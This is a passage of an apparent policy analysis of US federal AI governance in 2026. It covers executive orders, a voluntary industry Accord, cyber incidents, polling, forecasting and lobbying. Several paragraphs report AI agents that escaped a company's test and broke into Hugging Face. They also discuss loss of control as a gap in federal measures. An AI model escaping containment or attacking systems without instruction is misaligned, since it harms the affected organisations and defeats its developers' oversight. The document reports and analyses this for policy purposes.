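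The Accord has no penalties for companies that break their promises. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), argues that such promises can still shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. After an accident, for example, a court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Both routes are slow and usually begin after the harm.

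### The renaming order and the talks with China

Trump signed a separate order the same day, Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) covers both documents. According to Arnold & Porter, the renaming order places no duties on private parties and doesn't change any statutes or existing regulations and contracts. It gave officials no new information about any model and no power over its developer.

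Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and to say whether it should modify or replace the current definition of AI. Only Congress can enact the change, but a broader or narrower definition could affect which products fall under laws that use the current one. The order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and no text appears to have been released by early December.

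Trump has described the order as stronger than it is. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers people who still say "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In November he said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, but he did not explain for whom. The free-speech group FIRE replied in *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?* that the government can set the vocabulary of its own official documents, but that forcing companies to adopt it would raise serious First Amendment problems.

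The administration also opened talks with China. On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune reported that China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

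An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, US officials could explain that the agents had escaped a test and that the government had not ordered an attack. But officials can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI needed about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what companies in either country may build.

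### Flaws and outages in the autumn

In October researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws, some of them found with AI, that security workers called the month "Black October" (Mother Jones, *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers*, 2026). Two of the worst were in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and could have let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

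A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found one of the flaws, and the security company Wiz independently found both. Companies and PHP's maintainers then spent two months preparing a response before the public announcement, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. OpenAI said it and its partners had also involved CISA, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force.

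The maintainers released the fixes on October 21, and CISA urged everyone to install them. Five days later, CISA issued a binding directive giving civilian federal agencies until October 29 to do so. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security company CrowdStrike had by then seen only probing and failed attacks. This was probably the government's best response of the year. It learned of the danger early, AI developers helped, and CISA had legal authority to set a deadline. That authority did not extend to private hospitals or banks running the same software.

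It is unclear whether the clearinghouse Trump ordered in June played any part. On October 28 Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, described a platform called Gold Eagle, which uses AI to sort reports of flaws in critical infrastructure and is being prepared to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Its purpose is similar to the clearinghouse's, but MeriTalk's *CISA Official* does not connect the two. Gazlay also thought organizations could safely ignore most vulnerabilities, and he urged agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and on flaws attackers were known to exploit.

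In the week of November 16, a run of failures grounded flights across the country and disrupted Microsoft Outlook and JPMorgan Chase. Many people suspected AI, though the evidence was thin. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later told senators that a misconfigured router had caused the ground stop, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

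Mother Jones reports that officials publicly tied only one outage to AI, in an internal communications system at the NSA. Even that problem arose while the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued that AI now uncovers flaws so quickly that organizations must patch many systems at once, which strains equipment not built for it. His argument fits the NSA outage, but the public explanations for the other failures don't support it so far, although Mother Jones found that people inside the administration also suspected a common cause.

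Trump told Americans to "relax" and called the failures "individual events" (Matthews, 2026, *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*). Senators, however, warned that AI-enabled threats were catching up with the country's defenses (Miller, November 20, 2026, *Senators urge White House action as AI cyber threats escalate*). CISA then warned that attackers were using AI agents to speed up attacks on agencies and critical infrastructure (Waqas, December 1, 2026, *CISA Urges Agencies to Patch as AI Agents Speed Up Attacks*).

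The outages may change AI policy even if AI turns out to have had little to do with them. At a panel that MeriTalk covered, Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, said members of the incoming Democratic majority felt pressure to respond "whatever the cause". The outages had left people sleeping in airports for a weekend, whereas the July attack had no comparable effect on ordinary voters' lives.

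### What moved officials

The table pairs the main events with the decisions that followed. The lower figure for Mythos is measured from the White House meeting with Amodei, and the higher one from April 1.

| Event | Federal decision | Days between | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, April | Executive Order 14409, June 2 | 46 to 62 | No |
| Fable 5 released, June 9 | Export directive, June 12 | 3 | Yes, for 18 days |
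| Hugging Face discloses the attack, July 16 | Accord, September 29 | 75 | No |
| Fixes for PHP published, October 21 | Deadline for patching, October 26 | 5 | No, only civilian agencies |

Officials wrote their most detailed order after a company warned them about what its own product could do. After AI agents had broken into a company, the administration took longer to respond and settled for promises. The amount of harm therefore does not explain the strength of these responses, which counts against the common view that Washington acts on technology only after a disaster.

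Legal authority better explains how quickly the government acted. The Commerce Department and CISA each had a statute to rely on, and they acted within days. When the White House needed developers' consent, it took six to eleven weeks and ended up with terms the companies could accept. But it may also have been slower because designing a system for reviewing models takes longer than setting a deadline for installing a patch.

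Four cases are too few to establish what led the government to act, especially as the events overlapped. By late September the administration was dealing with the July attack, OpenAI's pause in training, the summit with Xi and public warnings from AI researchers. CBS News reports that one of these researchers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic that month and written that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Any of these events might have led to the Accord, and so might the companies' interest in avoiding something stricter. Press accounts of motives relied largely on unnamed officials, who may have had reasons to present a decision in a particular way. Events that officials ignored are also harder to find than events that led to an announcement.

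### What changed, and which risks the measures miss

The biggest change was in how much attention the government gave to AI. In 2025, a handful of members of Congress raised the risk of losing control of AI at a hearing about China. By the autumn of 2026, the president had signed an agreement about controlling AI models, and AI had become part of a summit between the world's two most powerful countries.

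The government's knowledge probably grew too, because officials saw at least one of the most capable models before its release. The public did not gain the same knowledge, because the framework is unpublished, results can stay secret, and CAISSI had stopped publishing assessments of American models in June. Congress must therefore judge the system largely on the word of the administration and the companies.

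Agencies' capacity lagged behind what they were asked to do. Trump told them to hire more cybersecurity specialists but gave them no new money. CISA, on which much of the June order depends, had lost more than 1,000 employees since he returned to office, and in the spring the administration had proposed cutting its programs by $700 million, according to Mother Jones. Bergin said that House Democrats might try to reverse cuts at federal agencies.

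Congress gave the executive branch no new power over frontier developers in response to these incidents, but the export directive showed that an existing law reaches further than most people had assumed. Officials did a good deal in 2026 but left almost no binding rules for developers, so their action is harder to rate.

The measures also cover some dangers much better than others. Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it counts as a covered frontier model. For now, the models that are best at hacking also tend to be strong in other fields, so the threshold may cover most of the systems that could help someone make a pathogen. But it could miss a specialized biological model, which Biden's 2023 order covered with a separate and much lower computing threshold. In September, Anthropic reported that it had shut down multiple efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that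 might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

The June order largely does not cover loss of control, such as the July attack. It deals with access to models before release and has no rules for containing agents during a company's own tests. Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law generally requires that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, so it fits poorly when agents attack without instructions. A national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5 calls for AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", but the Congressional Research Service explains that this applies to systems that national security agencies adopt. The Accord comes closest to covering loss of control, but a company can leave it without penalty.

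None of these measures deals directly with automated AI research. CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing this research. The Accord's internal controls might cover it if a company chose to apply them. But neither the June order nor the Accord requires a developer to tell the government how much of its research is done by AI systems.

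## What surveys and survey experiments show

Most Americans wanted the federal government to do more about AI even before the incidents of 2026. By September, large majorities also said they would accept slower development in exchange for safety. It is less clear how many would change their vote over AI, or which risks they want the government to address first.

### Support for regulation

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sixty-five percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll in May, 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation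 as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Quinnipiac University asked more detailed questions in a poll of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, after the Hugging Face attack and just before Trump and the six companies signed the Accord. The margin of error was 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The table gives some of the results from Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

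| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Which is the greater concern | 52% people using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents doing so |
| Making companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What American AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
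| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Effect of AI on people's daily lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |

The 86 percent figure is the most useful one for policy because the question mentioned a downside, though it left out others. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal points out that the results don't show how people would rank that against safety.

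A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked about several government priorities for AI on one scale, so they can be ranked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about half said so of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. Competing with China, Trump's main argument against slowing down, was therefore the priority that the fewest people rated highly. Republicans gave it more weight than Democrats did, and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

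The summer's incidents seem to have barely changed how people view AI in their own lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53 percent, a difference within the margin of error. People may have become more worried about catastrophe without expecting more harm in their daily lives.

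Wording matters a great deal in these polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in *New Polling* that 81 percent of voters in competitive House districts preferred guardrails and 8 percent preferred no regulation. Almost nobody wants a powerful technology to go entirely unregulated, so offering that as the alternative produces a lopsided result whatever people think of a particular law.

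Americans are more divided over who should be in charge of AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, men and voters over 65 preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters preferred the technology industry to monitor its own products. In a University of Georgia poll of 1,000 people in October 2026, nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, as did 61 percent of Republicans (*Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Opinion may have shifted in those ten months, but the polls used different questions and sampled different populations, so they can't establish that it did.

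### What voters will act on

On September 29 Quinnipiac published separate results for registered voters, with a headline that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy described the question as a choice between a candidate who wanted guardrails and wanted to "slow it down a bit" and one who was "more go, go, go".

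The survey asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates who differed only on AI. Real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, and most voters already favor a party. A Republican who prefers the guardrails candidate in the survey can still vote for a Republican who opposes guardrails. The 71 percent figure therefore shows the direction of opinion, but it is of little use for estimating how many votes a candidate would gain or lose.

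Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also suggests that many voters had not yet connected AI to their party loyalties. Forty-two percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 29 percent trusted Republicans more, but 16 percent had no opinion. On the other six issues, which included health care and immigration, only 4 to 6 percent had no opinion.

An NBC News exit poll from the November midterms gave a more direct measure of importance, although press accounts describe its subject differently. According to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same 56 percent total but describes the subject as "AI and data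 centers".

The difference matters to anyone using the result as evidence about frontier models. People object to data centers mainly because of near-term concerns about electricity prices, water, noise and the local environment. If the question named only data centers, it did not measure concern about loss of control. If it named both, a voter angry about a power bill and a voter afraid of runaway AI could have given the same answer.

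CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters' views of data centers tracked their views of AI. But in Georgia, 61 percent of Republicans wanted more federal regulation of AI while 47 percent opposed new data centers, so one attitude is not simply a proxy for the other.

CBS also found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. The networks had arranged to share a single survey for 2026, according to *2026 United States elections*, so this doesn't independently confirm NBC's result. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. A Marquette poll before the election also found that data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among Wisconsin voters' concerns, even though most of them disliked the facilities.

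Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. The mandate is clearest on data centers, because people voted on them directly. In one tally of 41 local measures to restrict construction, voters sided against the industry on 40. No comparable vote tested support for licensing frontier models or requiring companies to report accidents. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that acting on AI is popular, but spend a two-year term on electricity rates without addressing frontier models.

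### Officials and experts

Officials may want something different from their voters. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most favored government oversight of AI, Republicans moved toward majority support between the two surveys, and many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The results are dated, and local officials have no say over frontier models, but the surveys show that officials' opinions can change quickly after a new product appears.

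Federal policymakers are harder to survey well. There are only 535 members of Congress, many offices refuse questionnaires, and a member who answers may have an aide fill out the form. Anonymous staff can speak more freely, but those who answer questions on AI risk are probably already interested in it. The informal count that found about 20 members taking general AI seriously avoided this problem by using public statements.

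In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A president could cite the survey to justify a larger safety research budget, but not a slowdown. The survey predates the models that alarmed officials in 2026.

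In a more recent letter, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for help in pacing automated AI research. The signers were self-selected, so the letter shows that many insiders hold this view but not what share of them do.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think attention to long-term risk has made the government worse at dealing with near-term issues. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now."

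Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this complaint as the Distraction Argument. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is doing today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

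They find little support for any of the four. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives also dominated debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Politicians still worked on current problems. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

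One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may not regard the paper as neutral. It does concede some tradeoffs. For instance, removing biased or toxic material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The Distraction Argument can be made stronger by applying it to the government and leaving out the motives of executives:

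1. Officials have a limited amount of time, staff and political capital to spend on AI.
2. Warnings about long-horizon risk lead them to spend more of it on that risk.
3. The warnings do not increase the total by enough to make up for this.
4. The work they give up would have reduced present harms.
5. Therefore the warnings leave people less protected from present harms.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI, nine of them on near-term issues. After a series of alarming warnings, it holds twenty, twelve of them on near-term issues. The near-term share has fallen from 90 to 60 percent, but the number of near-term hearings has risen by three. Near-term issues get less attention only if their share shrinks by a larger factor than the total grows, so evidence that catastrophe takes up a bigger part of the debate doesn't by itself show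 that near-term issues have lost attention.

### The experiments

The best direct test of distraction among the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total, according to Hoes's summary as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

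Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. They then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

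The experiments assigned headlines at random, so they can show what the headlines caused. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, since participants read only a few and answered soon afterward. They also measured worry, and participants could raise one rating without having to lower another.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI to learn what would get the public involved. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilization, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, long-term risks hold the public's attention less well than these everyday concerns. Their lead organization, the Seismic Foundation, works on public engagement with AI, so it has a stake in which messages succeed. The preprint also came out in November 2025, before AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.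 In September 2026, 73 percent of adults told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, so warnings of extinction might now do better.

### Scarcer attention in Washington

The strongest reply to Hoes and Gilardi is that officials face limits that survey respondents don't. A committee that spends a morning on loss of control can't use that morning for discrimination in lending. Floor time is even scarcer, and a senator may be able to ask the party leader for only one AI bill a year. A bill on deepfakes could therefore lose its place to another AI bill even if every member stayed just as worried about deepfakes.

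Observational evidence addresses this question more directly, but it can't isolate the effect of talk about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as such talk increased, and that organizations working on AI ethics kept their funding. This is hard to reconcile with severe crowding out. But ChatGPT could have raised interest in both subjects, and interest in ethics might have grown even faster without the competition. Swoboda and colleagues raise the same kind of objection when they attribute the link between existential risk and investment to ChatGPT.

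The federal record offers little support for the distraction claim. Congress had failed to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act for four years before warnings of extinction became common in Washington in 2023, so those warnings can't explain the early failures. Biden's main AI order that year devoted most of its principles to near-term issues, and only one of Schumer's nine Senate forums was about alignment and doomsday. In 2025, when Congress heard from more AI witnesses than ever, it passed the Take It Down Act. Trump's officials did drop earlier work on discrimination, but they objected to it on ideological grounds and did not say they needed the time to work on loss of control.

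Crowding out is more plausible inside an agency with a fixed budget. CAISI has $10 million a year, and an expert who spends a month testing whether a model can attack a network can't spend that month testing whether it treats job applicants fairly. Congress could remove much of that conflict by appropriating more money, though hiring would take time.

Researchers could test the claim on Congress itself with a field experiment. They could brief a random selection of congressional offices on loss of control and the others on an unrelated subject, then compare how much each group did on near-term AI bills over the following year. The experiment would still miss effects on party leaders, who decide which bills reach a floor vote and are too few to divide into groups.

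Other AI controversies can also draw attention away from safety. After the midterms, Democrats promised investigations of data centers, surveillance, chip exports and the ties between the White House and the industry, according to Lau and colleagues. House and Senate panels were due to take up a scandal over the personal life of Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China in early December. In November more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. Its members will be competing for hearing time with issues that anger voters more or attract more press coverage.

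## Why the federal response came late

The federal government was slow to act on long-term risks well before AI took up much of its time, so competition for hearing time can delay a bill but does not fully explain the late response to AI. The usual explanations are uncertainty about the technology, a shortage of experts in government, industry influence, rivalry with China and the structure of American politics. Some people deny that there was any harmful delay.

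Until spring 2026 the government had required almost nothing of frontier developers beyond answering one survey. Then, between June and September, Trump set up a review process for new models, his Commerce Department blocked two of them for 18 days, and he signed an agreement with six companies on controlling their systems. A condition that held throughout both periods can help explain the delay, but it can't explain on its own why the government began to do more.

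### Uncertainty about the technology

Nobody could give officials a reliable date for advanced AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and three-in-four by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

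The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, expects much faster progress. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. In August 2026 it judged that real progress had run at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent of that pace, developers would have an "automated coder" by mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

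The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. An automated coder could exist years before a system that outperforms nearly every office worker. The AI Futures Project also assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. But even for a single milestone, the uncertainty among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts spans decades, from 2039 to 2065.

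The AI Futures Project's simplest model shows why even near-term dates are hard to pin down. Let U be coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. If U − 1 doubles every T months, uplift reaches a target U* after

T × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)] months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that U is 2 today, that an automated coder requires a U of 20, and that T is 5 months. These estimates put an automated coder about 21 months away. But Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 13 months using Anthropic's figure and 33 to 44 months using METR's. Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the date by more than two years.

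Forecasters also change their minds. During 2025, Kokotajlo and a colleague moved their AGI forecasts later, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An official who planned around their forecasts would have had to slow preparations and then speed them up within about a year.

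David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. AI fits this pattern fairly well. Rules written in 2016 might have covered the wrong systems, and when the Commerce Department intervened ten years later, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two models. Collingridge advised governments to favor decisions they could easily correct, rather than simply wait.

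His advice matters because uncertainty does not count equally against every measure. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure costing C would prevent a share s of that loss. The measure is worthwhile if

p × L × s > C.

The numbers in the table are invented, with L set at $1 trillion. One official thinks p is 1 percent and another thinks it is 10 percent.

| | Small testing program | Broad licensing system |
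|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.1 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of loss prevented | 2% | 30% |
| Expected benefit if p is 1% | $0.2 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected benefit if p is 10% | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| Worthwhile if p exceeds | 0.5% | 6.7% |

Both officials should support the testing program, even though their estimates differ tenfold. They should reach opposite conclusions on licensing, because its 6.7 percent threshold lies between their estimates. Real choices are more complicated, because a bad rule can increase the danger, which makes s negative, and waiting has some value if better evidence is coming and the measure will still be available later.

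Uncertainty is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a licensing law, but a poor one for why Congress kept a testing center's budget at $10 million a year, since inexpensive preparation was worth funding under almost any forecast. Uncertainty about when advanced AI would arrive also can't explain the change in 2026, because forecasts of the date did not converge that spring.

Uncertainty about current abilities did shrink. Officials did not have to decide when AGI would arrive to verify the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had also forecast the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that any model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On May 8, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours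 and 6 minutes.

### Thin expertise

From 1974 to 1995 Congress had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. Committees asked it for studies, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the work. The staff usually set out several policy options without recommending one. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, they stopped funding the office, which House Republicans had called wasteful and hostile to their party's interests.

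In its last years, the office cost about $22 million a year, which is more than twice what the Commerce Department's testing center gets now, even without adjusting for inflation. Several European parliaments set up similar offices, some of which still operate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has taken over part of the work and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created the original office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

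Executive agencies, by contrast, have trouble hiring because they can't match what frontier developers pay. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, tops out a little under $200,000 a year, though special rules let agencies pay some specialists more. Officials who can't judge a technical claim themselves have to rely on people who can, many of whom work for those developers. Industry's large share of congressional witnesses, which Leach criticized, is one result.

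A lack of expertise was probably not the main cause of the delay, because officials already knew of the danger and did not hire more experts before acting. The 2016 White House report described machines escaping human control, and some of the best-known AI researchers gave senators the same warning in 2023. CISA shrank between Trump's return to office and his signing of the June order.

The shortage better explains how officials acted than why they acted late. The export ban was poorly suited to the problem it addressed, and the testing center, where the government's evaluators work, played only a peripheral part in it. The shortage also partly reflects how little priority the work had. Britain has fewer AI researchers to draw on and still built a much larger testing institute.

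### Industry influence

A company that would have to obey a rule has a strong reason to fight it, while the rule's benefits are spread over millions of people who each have little reason to organize. This should lead to weak rules, especially when the affected companies are rich and united. Frontier developers are rich but not united.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, up 61 percent from a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The main figures in the companies' own filings total $5.79 million, a difference that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to accounting methods. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

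The timing of this spending makes it a less convincing explanation for the long inaction. POGO puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026, when the government did most. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and $6 million in 2025. The companies seem to have been responding to the threat of regulation at least as much as preventing it. After the June export ban, for example, federal rules for releasing new models became one of the main subjects of their lobbying, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

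Larger technology companies had been lobbying for longer. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026. But such totals cover every issue a company lobbies on. Anthropic's third-quarter filing listed child safety, chip exports, electricity costs and the order renaming AI. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors.

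Campaign money is easier to sort by goal because two rival networks of super PACs spent most of it. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

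| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
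| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Other counts give lower totals. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 congressional races.

The table seems to contradict the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safety, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". It shows that Public First spent more than its rival. However, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections. Amodei separately gave the network $1 million.

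Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had set out to copy the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of running ads on popular subjects instead of cryptocurrency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026).

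Their most expensive fight was over Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the attack on Bores that Greg Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

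Elections are only one way for companies to gain influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. Wei was then a fellow at RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the government. The study defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company has not captured officials if it persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if it lobbies for a bad one and loses.

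The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They named agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider) as a channel for industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Yet most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and none of the experts the team contacted worked for a developer at the time. The interviews help show how industry influence might work, but 17 opinions can't measure how much it changed policy.

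Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which draws on news coverage of major AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found similarities to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a reasonable place to find such methods, but they overrepresent the ones journalists notice.

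Some developers also asked for rules. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models, and Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks. A cynic can also explain this with the oldest theory of capture, in which large companies favor strict rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. Together, the two theories are too flexible, because they cover both companies that oppose regulation and companies that request it. The record still shows that industry has been better at stopping federal laws than at getting the ones it wants. Neither Altman's licensing agency nor the ban on state AI laws that other parts of the industry wanted came into being.

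### Rivalry with China

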